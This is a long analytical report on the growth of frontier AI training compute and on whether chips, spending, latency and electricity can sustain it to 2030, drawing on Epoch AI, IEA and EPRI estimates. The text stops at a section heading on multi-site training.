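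Llama 3.1 provides a check on this method because its hardware is public too. According to Epoch AI, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At full speed, these chips would have done about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean the chips ran at about 37 percent of their peak. That is close to the 40 percent or so that estimators often assume when they have no better information.

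OpenAI has never published these details for GPT-4, but it is rumoured to have trained the model on about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for around 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 40 percent of that speed the run would have used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25. An error of a third in any one of the four factors would change the result by a third, which matters little for a trend that covers several powers of ten.

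A company's total computing capacity can be estimated from its power capacity or its spending. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the power needs of each chip generation to estimate that this equals the computing capacity of about 1.7 million H100 chips, up from 400,000 a year earlier. OpenAI also reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 910,000 H100s for the whole year, which is between the totals for the start and end of the year.

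A company divides its chips among experiments, training and serving customers, so its total computing power is a poor guide to how much it used to train any single model. Epoch AI has only limited data on the training of closed models since early 2025. The largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates of growth since then are partly extrapolated.

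### Fivefold growth and its parts

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The 90 percent interval for annual growth is fourfold to sixfold. That range matters a great deal for forecasts, because over five years fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by about 7,800.

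Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year, compared with 4.2-fold when training compute is measured directly over the same period, because some models lack data on one or more of the parts. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, by about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models have data on this.

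Runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years. A developer who starts a run early commits to the chips and methods of that date, while a competitor who starts later can use better ones and may finish at the same time. Suppose better methods make each operation worth three times as much every year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations. A run that lasts T years and ends on a fixed date is then worth

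T × (3 × 1.35)^(−T)

This is highest when T = 1 / ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI gets the same answer from these rates. An 18-month run would achieve about 30 percent less than an 8.6-month run, despite taking twice as long.

Since 2020, the length of the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft, because developers can add new chips partway through a run, and slower progress in methods would make longer runs worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces this source of growth, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

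### Cheaper chips and larger bills

The price-performance of chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold, spending on the largest run has to grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4-fold a year

Epoch AI estimates training costs separately and finds that they grow 3.5-fold a year, almost the same.

The division assumes that both rates apply to the same years, that developers get the same share of their chips' peak speed each year, and that what they pay follows the price of new chips. These assumptions are only roughly true. The price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, and in 2026 many developers paid rising rents for old chips. Longer training runs don't affect the result, because a developer pays for every hour a chip works.

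Over six years, these rates would make an operation 11 times cheaper and the largest run 16,000 times bigger, so that run would cost about 1,400 times as much. Cheaper chips have lowered the cost of a run of any given size, but training at the frontier is still expensive. Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 350 million hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, that would cost more than $800 million, compared with $60 million for Llama 3.1.

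### A growing share of the world's chips

The largest training runs have also grown faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. If the largest run still grew fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI computing power would then double every year, which could continue only until the share reached 100 percent.

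This calculation assumes that the whole increase comes from using more computing power at once, but part of it has come from longer runs, which need no extra chips. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, the computing power in use grows only 3.6-fold, and its share of the total rises by about 43 percent a year instead of doubling. In an earlier estimate, from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the share hardly rises, because the computing power in the largest runs grows 2.4-fold a year and the stock of Nvidia chips grows 2.3-fold.

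How soon the share becomes a problem depends on where it starts. If Grok 4's run lasted 100 days, it needed the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, perhaps 2 percent of the AI computing that existed at the time. Based on the holdings of Google, the best-equipped company, Epoch AI estimates that one developer could probably devote about 26 percent of the world's chips to a single run. A share that starts at 2 percent in 2025 and doubles every year reaches 26 percent in early 2029. If it instead rises by 43 percent a year until runs stop lengthening in 2027, and doubles yearly after that, it reaches 26 percent less than a year later. These dates rest on rough inputs, but fivefold growth would be hard to sustain far into the 2030s unless chip production also sped up.

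Whole companies are also taking a growing share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers or to other uses, such as recommending posts on social media. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled each year. If the two companies started with a combined 20 percent and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the total kept tripling, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five.

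### Four limits to 2030

The most detailed study of how far training could grow is Epoch AI's from August 2024, which examined whether training compute could continue to grow fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and six years of such growth would bring them to about 2 × 10^29. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about as large a jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

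For each of four possible limits, the study estimated what would be available by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain only part of the supply.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
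| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | a batch of text at a time, in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would probably become the first limit and chips the second.

A run of that size would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would need about 290 days with 16-bit numbers, or half as long with 8-bit numbers, which the study predicted would become standard. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's output, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million H100-equivalents. The study identified the main obstacles as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and arithmetic dies into one chip.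 The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of this packaging. The study projected that output of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, and its middle projection included enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 operations.

Data had by far the widest range. The study put the indexed web at about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set. A model trained on all of it could also have 30 times as many parameters, so the run could be 900 times as large, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10^29 therefore requires repeating text, adding pictures and video, or using synthetic data. The study left synthetic data out of its totals, but estimated that if one model wrote the training text for another with ten times its training compute, the second model might need only about twice as much computation as it would with natural text.

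### The latency wall

Adding chips speeds up a training run only up to a point, because some steps can't start until others finish. The study calls this limit the latency wall. It is the least familiar of the four, and it would remain even with unlimited chips, power and data.

A developer trains a model on one batch of text at a time. The chips can process all the tokens in a batch together, but they have to finish and update the parameters before they start the next batch. Within a batch, the calculation has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards and then backwards. Each layer involves four successive matrix multiplications in each direction, so eight in all. Even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds to start and finish on an A100, and the eight chips in a server need about 9.2 microseconds to share the results. Each layer therefore takes at least

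8 × (4.5 + 9.2) ≈ 110 microseconds

for every batch, however many chips the developer has.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but only up to the critical batch size. Beyond that, the extra tokens mostly repeat information the rest of the batch already provides about how to adjust the parameters. The study assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size OpenAI reportedly reached with GPT-4.

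The study rounds the delay up to 120 microseconds a layer and finds that the largest model a developer could train in nine months has 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. This leaves a tenth of a second for each batch, enough to pass through about 850 layers. Training the model would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the study's forecast for 2030.

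The largest possible training run shrinks when many servers have to cooperate on each multiplication, because signals between servers take longer. In the study's example of a cluster of 300 million H100s, each layer takes 400 microseconds, which limits a run to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The limit falls faster than the delay rises because a larger model needs both more batches and more layers. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, N, the time a run needs grows as N^(4/3) while its compute grows as N². The largest possible run is then proportional to the delay raised to the power −3/2, so halving the delay allows a run 2.8 times as large.

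To do this, engineers can put more chips in each server, connect servers more directly, or write faster communication software, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. They might also use fewer layers, since researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little harm. If the critical batch size grows with the model, as some conjecture, the limit rises by about another factor of ten.

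Spreading a training run over distant data centres adds limited delay because the sites need to exchange results only once per batch. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting American data centres. With two trips per batch, a 300-day run could still have 240 million batches, enough for about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The amount of data in each exchange is a tighter limit. With a single network switch at each site, the exchange would take about five seconds, and the largest run would be only 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But developers can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips.

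The study considered pretraining, where the text already exists. Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. If an attempt is 100,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each round takes about 17 minutes, and only about 24,000 rounds fit in nine months. Developers can avoid part of the wait by training the model on attempts that a slightly older version of it wrote. But for tasks that take an agent hours or days, waiting could limit training long before the wall in the study does.

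### The forecast two years later

Training compute has grown at least as fast as the study assumed. Epoch AI now estimates the trend at fivefold a year instead of fourfold. Training compute would need to grow only about threefold a year to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

Chip production has also grown quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 alone, a growth rate near the top of the range in the 2024 study. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million, the number required in the study, in late 2027. Even at 50 percent a year, it would do so by the end of 2029.

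The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is currently SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion is expected to be the largest by January 2028, with 3.7 million. Capacity would then be doubling only about every eleven months, and Hyperion would fall short of the roughly 5 million that the past trend implies. Companies could still announce larger projects, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open by then are probably already under construction.

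Hyperion would have less than a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the study's projected training run. A developer attempting such a run in 2030 would therefore have to combine several sites or build much larger ones. Both are possible according to the study, and nothing since has shown otherwise. Its main forecast is still plausible, though no publicly known training run has yet come within a factor of 100 of the projected size.

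### Memory and packaging

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced logic dies. The estimates are based on sales, inventories and the specifications of each chip.

A designer can get more arithmetic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. If the four designers took all the advanced dies in the world, they would have about eight times as many as in 2025. Taking all the memory and packaging would give them barely a tenth more, so AI chips can increase their use of these two only about as fast as manufacturers expand production.

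The main bottleneck in production has already moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the four designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 percent. China had been a large buyer of high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, just before American export controls closed that market. The four designers took up the memory that this freed, but they can't gain from such a shift again.

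By May 2026 all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three, and for the machines that print the chips.

Newer chips use more memory for the same computing power, so they don't relieve the shortage. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the H100, and about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed. That is 115 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent of computing power, over 40 percent more than the H100 itself has. In 2024 one research firm expected production of this memory to grow by about 45 percent a year until 2028. If production grew no faster than that and chips kept the same ratio of memory to computing power, sales of computing power could not continue to grow 2.5-fold.

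Output has so far grown much faster than that forecast implies. The computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI sees hints that growth in new capacity is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's reported sales. The next bottleneck may be the supply of dies that do the chips' arithmetic. Rubin uses the same advanced production process as the chips in many phones and computers, so AI will take a larger share of that process's capacity than it did in 2025.

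### When spending stops growing

Factories can expand if somebody pays for them, so in the longer term growth depends on how much money developers can raise. In 2024 the largest training systems had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 to $5 billion, including buildings and networks. The system that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and costs about $22 to $28 billion. The cost of the largest systems has therefore multiplied by about 2.35 each year. At that rate, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

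Some forecasters expect a bill of $140 billion to be just about possible but not one of $770 billion, unless AI has become a far larger business by then. If spending on the largest system levelled off around 2028, its computing power could grow only as fast as the computing power a dollar buys. The largest systems' computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the rate these forecasters use, the next 2,000-fold increase would take more than 22 years. At the newer estimate of 1.49-fold, it would take 19 years.

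This projection may be somewhat too low. If spending grew by 10 percent a year rather than staying flat, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050. Chip designers could also accept lower profits, but even if profits made up 60 percent of a system's cost and competition removed them all, the gain would equal less than three years of growth at the slower rate. The projection could also be too high, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales, and flat sales might slow how quickly chips improve.

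Epoch AI expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction, so if it grows faster than profits, they will have to rely more on lenders and investors.

Once the leading developers have taken most of the available chips, their computing power can grow fourfold a year only if the total supply does too. If computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, total spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is nearly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

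Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been tripling every year and spending then stays flat. The stock would still double in the first year, because it is small compared with a year's purchases, and grow by about 75 percent in the second. Growth would then fall gradually towards 49 percent, though this ignores chips that wear out. A slowdown after 2028 would therefore be spread over several years rather than sudden.

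### The case for continued growth

The longest record shows training compute growing between five- and sixfold a year. According to *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), early systems from around 2010 used about 10^14 FLOP and the largest models of 2026 use over 10^26, a trillionfold increase. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argues that people misjudge such trends because human intuition evolved for linear change, and that the explosion in computing has only just begun.

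Suleyman describes the trillionfold increase as growth in training data, but FLOPs count operations, and data have grown far more slowly. Microsoft also sells computing power and benefits when customers expect to need more. The main weakness of the argument is that the early growth was cheap. Researchers in 2010 could use a thousand times more computing without anybody building a factory or a power station for them. Another thousandfold increase from 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost over $800 billion at March 2026 rental prices, or about $170 billion after four more years of progress in price-performance. The long record of growth is a reason to expect a few more years of it, but it is little evidence about growth that needs a noticeable part of the world's income.

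Revenue is better evidence, because the argument for a slowdown assumes that AI will not become a much larger business. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, a pace Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026 and expected its data centres to need more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

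These companies can probably sustain rapid growth for another two years, partly by taking chips that others use now. Beyond that, growth depends on how much work AI can do. The world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI took over tasks worth 5 percent of this, it would produce $3 trillion a year, enough to justify a much larger investment than today's. But if it proved useful mainly for programming and a few other jobs, investors would have no reason to pay for a $770 billion system.

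Higher revenue helps pay for training, but serving the customers who provide it also takes chips. In May 2026 a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for model tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers then have to divide their chips between serving customers and training. Using chips more efficiently has helped. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

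Neither continued growth nor a slowdown caused by lack of money would make hardware abundant enough to stop limiting AI training. If growth continues, it will be because developers still find larger runs worth several times as much money each year. If it stops for lack of money, developers will want more chips than they can afford. There would be a surplus only if larger runs stopped being useful while factories kept expanding. The unsold servers of November 2026 might be an early sign of that, but they appeared in a year when most rents for computing hardware had risen.

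## Whether energy will be plentiful where training needs it

"Energy" in the abundance claim could mean the world's total electricity supply, the price of electricity, or the power a developer can get at one site by a given date. Energy is an amount of electricity, measured in watt-hours, while power is the rate at which it is delivered, measured in watts. A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

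The world produces far more electricity than AI uses, and electricity is a small part of the cost of training. But developers often wait years for power at the site they have chosen, and they can't start training there until they get it. The premise that energy will be plentiful therefore holds fairly well for total supply and price, but not for delivery.

### Data centres and the world's electricity

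Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. These amounts equal average power draws of 55 and 108 gigawatts. The agency puts data centres' share of world electricity at 1.5 percent in 2025 and about 3 percent in 2030.

World electricity use grew 3 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for data centres, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But the world uses roughly 32,000 TWh, so 3 percent growth is nearly 1,000 TWh, about twice what all data centres use. The IEA expects data centre use to grow over five years by about half of what the world added in 2025.

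Data centres use a small share of electricity in the IEA's forecast partly because many of them cannot connect to the grid, so the small share is weaker evidence that energy will be plentiful than it seems. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, a slower rate of about 25 percent a year. It considers faster growth less likely before 2030 because of bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips, and more possible after that.

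The demand is also concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. By its figures, that would be about 5 percent of the power supply in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but 50 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain.

Forecasts for the United States vary widely. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research group for the electricity industry, expects American data centres to use between 380 and 790 TWh in 2030, up from between 177 and 192 TWh in 2024. The upper figure is more than four-fifths of the IEA's forecast for data centres worldwide. It would also be 19 percent of the electricity the United States generated in 2023. American electricity use hardly grew between 2005 and 2023.

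Investors seem to regard equipment as scarcer than energy. The IEA studied share prices and found no sign that AI was raising the value of energy companies in general, because AI's demand for energy is too small. But shares in companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment have become more closely tied to AI.

### From chips to megawatts

The power a training run needs is the number of chips multiplied by the power each chip needs, including its share of everything around it. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts. Eight of them share a server with ordinary processors, fans and network equipment. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, gives the server's maximum draw as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip.

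The building then needs power for cooling and loses some in distribution. Engineers measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a site divided by the power of its computing equipment. Large AI data centres typically have a PUE between 1.1 and 1.3. With a PUE of 1.2, each H100 needs

1,275 × 1.2 = 1,530 watts

EPRI uses a figure of 1,500 watts per chip, which matches xAI's data centre in Memphis, where peak capacity was 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's 2024 study used 1,700 watts. At those rates, Llama 3.1's 16,000 chips needed between 24 and 27 megawatts.

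AI chips account for only about 40 percent of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but better cooling can't save much more. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, cannot fall below 1, so a site at 1.1 could cut its power by at most 9 percent. Halving the energy per operation on the chip would save far more, provided the power used by the equipment around it fell in proportion.

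### What electricity adds to the cost

An H100 that draws 1.7 kilowatts uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Epoch AI gives for data centres in 2024. Renting the chip cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so electricity was about 6 percent of the cost. That share is roughly double what the 21.5 gigawatt-hours given earlier for Llama 3.1 would suggest, because that figure is close to what the chips alone would use at 700 watts each.

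If electricity doubled in price, training would cost about 6 percent more. Few developers would train a smaller model for that reason, so electricity nearly meets the practical test of abundance on price.

New power stations would cost more, but still much less than the chips. In 2024 Epoch AI put the construction cost of a gas plant at about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. The H100s that a kilowatt could run cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all its own power plants, including fuel and other running costs, would add around 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs.

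It expected this to reach 40 percent by 2030. It projected that by then a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each operation would use a quarter of the energy, so a dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power. Newer trends suggest a smaller rise. If computing per dollar grows 49 percent a year and computing per watt grows 40 percent, the power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips rises by about 45 percent in six years.

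*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) points out that American electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Households and factories may therefore notice a shortage that hardly affects an AI developer's budget.

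### How the power of a run grows

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, but the power of the largest runs has only a little more than doubled. Chips do more operations per watt each year, and a longer run spreads the same work over more time. EPRI combines these in one formula:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With compute growing fourfold, efficiency 1.4-fold and run length 1.26-fold, power grows 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3-fold a year.

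| Yearly growth factor | Past trend | EPRI's forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Computing per watt | 1.26 to 1.40 | 1.33 to 1.52 |
| Length of a run | 1.26 to 1.50 | 1.10 to 1.20 |
| Power of the largest run | 2.2 | 2.2 to 2.9 |

The lower past figure for efficiency comes from 47 chips used for machine learning, and the higher one from nine widely used AI chips. EPRI's upper forecast also assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would double efficiency, but only once. Power grows faster in the forecast than in the past mainly because training runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate, so developers have to use more chips at once.

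OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 22 megawatts, and xAI's Grok 3 needed about 150. EPRI expects the largest runs to need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 range is wide because small differences in annual growth compound. If demand starts at 80 megawatts in early 2025, it reaches 4 gigawatts after five years of growing 2.2-fold a year, or 16 gigawatts if it grows 2.9-fold a year.

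Recent construction is closer to the lower rate. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity of computing equipment at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The largest site's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, which implies that energy efficiency has improved by about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent measured on individual chips.

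The formula can mislead if the rates affect one another. A developer who can't get enough power may accept slower growth in compute, and one with more efficient chips may train a larger model instead of using less power. EPRI acknowledges this and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply the power.

A training run that used 10 gigawatts, near the middle of the 2030 forecast, would need more power than the largest American power plant can generate, about 7 gigawatts. The biggest aluminium smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power in the world, need 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts.

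### Waiting for a connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Before connecting a large new power plant or user, the grid operator simulates how the connection would change the flow of power at peak demand. If any line or transformer would be overloaded, somebody has to pay for an upgrade and build it.

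Grid operators handle connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for them, so developers submit projects they may never build, or submit the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue, because those studies assumed the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

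By October 2025, data centres had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where the record demand from all users combined was 85.9 gigawatts. Much of the requested capacity is speculative, so the total is a poor measure of how much power AI needs. But serious projects still have to wait behind speculative ones.

An approved connection also needs equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, took 24 to 30 months to deliver before the AI boom and now take four to five years, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University. *The Great Power Up*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that gas turbines and engines are even scarcer. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. New transmission lines typically take about ten years.

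Regulators, local opposition and limited grid capacity have blocked or paused some projects. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press reports from October, reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle then issued a legal notice to protect itself financially if the project was late or never finished. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after residents' protests led to an environmental review. NYU DRI reports that the utility AEP has paused all new data centre connections in Ohio because its grid cannot carry the load.

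### Forecasts that power will stop growth

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. The research firm Gartner warns that limited access to power, rather than to chips, could halt the growth of data centres by the end of the decade, according to Amir (2026) in *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* In April 2025, Epoch AI also named power as the likely constraint and forecast that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

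NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. According to The Week, Goldman Sachs estimates that companies may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term.

A large shortfall could delay growth without stopping it. EPRI expected AI's total power capacity to grow by 60 to 70 percent a year. If companies had only half the planned capacity at some date but kept growing at that rate, they would be about a year and a half behind schedule. Growth would halt only if new connections, turbines and private power plants all stopped adding to the supply, whereas the evidence from 2026 shows them arriving late.

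### Two years to a gigawatt

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, much less than the 55 months (about 4.6 years) that a typical power plant waits for a grid connection. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took or were expected to take between 1 and 3.6 years to build.

The two waiting times measure different things. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun until the whole site reaches 1 gigawatt. It excludes any years spent beforehand looking for a site or waiting in a connection queue. The sample also consists of unusually large projects by rich companies, and a project that never obtained power would not be counted as a slow one. The figure shows that construction can be fast once a company has found a way to power the site, but not that companies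 in general can have a gigawatt in two years.

Some past estimates were too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger sites would take longer to build, which would slow the growth of computing power. It forecast that Meta's Hyperion site would have more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Meta now appears to be about two years ahead of that, since Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028.

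### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid much of the queue by generating its own power. Works in Progress reports that xAI's Memphis data centre could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that xAI had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

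Developers might pay almost any price for power that arrives a few months sooner, even though electricity is cheap, because the chips it runs can earn so much in that time. A gigawatt can run about 670,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. At $2.35 an hour per chip, they would earn about $1.1 billion a month in rent, more than the roughly $900 million it cost to build a gas plant of that size in 2024. The owner has to pay for the chips out of that rent, however, and turbines have probably become more expensive since then.

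On-site generation has its own bottlenecks. Turbines need maintenance and sometimes fail, and the load from AI chips can swing by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply requires generating capacity 30 to 70 percent above the data centre's demand, so a 1-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts. Because turbines are scarce, the IEA doubts that building on-site generation is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. By spring 2026, only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

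Solar power avoids the turbine shortage and has become cheap. The average cost from large solar plants fell from 41.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents in 2024, according to a personal essay by mariohsouto (2026). But solar panels produce the most power around noon, and a training run also needs power at night.

In Texas, electricity has become plentiful at some hours and remained scarce at others. Between late 2020 and September 2025, the highest solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 to 29.8 gigawatts. The price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93 percent of the price in the most expensive hour to 39 percent. Companies responded by building batteries, which could deliver 8.6 gigawatts by October 2025, up from almost nothing in 2020, according to Works in Progress.

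Battery prices have fallen by almost 99 percent since 1990, but most grid batteries run down within a few hours. A 1-gigawatt site that relied on solar power would need 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more to get through several cloudy days. Solar panels and batteries can therefore greatly reduce the gas a data centre burns more easily than they can eliminate its need for gas turbines.

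### Using the grid's idle capacity

Utilities build their grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, which leaves much of the equipment idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites researchers who estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agreed to reduce their use at peak times. The reductions would total 0.25 percent of the data centres' yearly electricity use, equivalent to 22 hours at full power.

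Losing 22 hours would hardly matter to a training run that lasts several months. But it is difficult to slow thousands of chips together, at short notice, without losing work or disturbing the grid. Batteries or on-site generators could cover those hours instead. Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, though there are early proposals.

### One run at many sites

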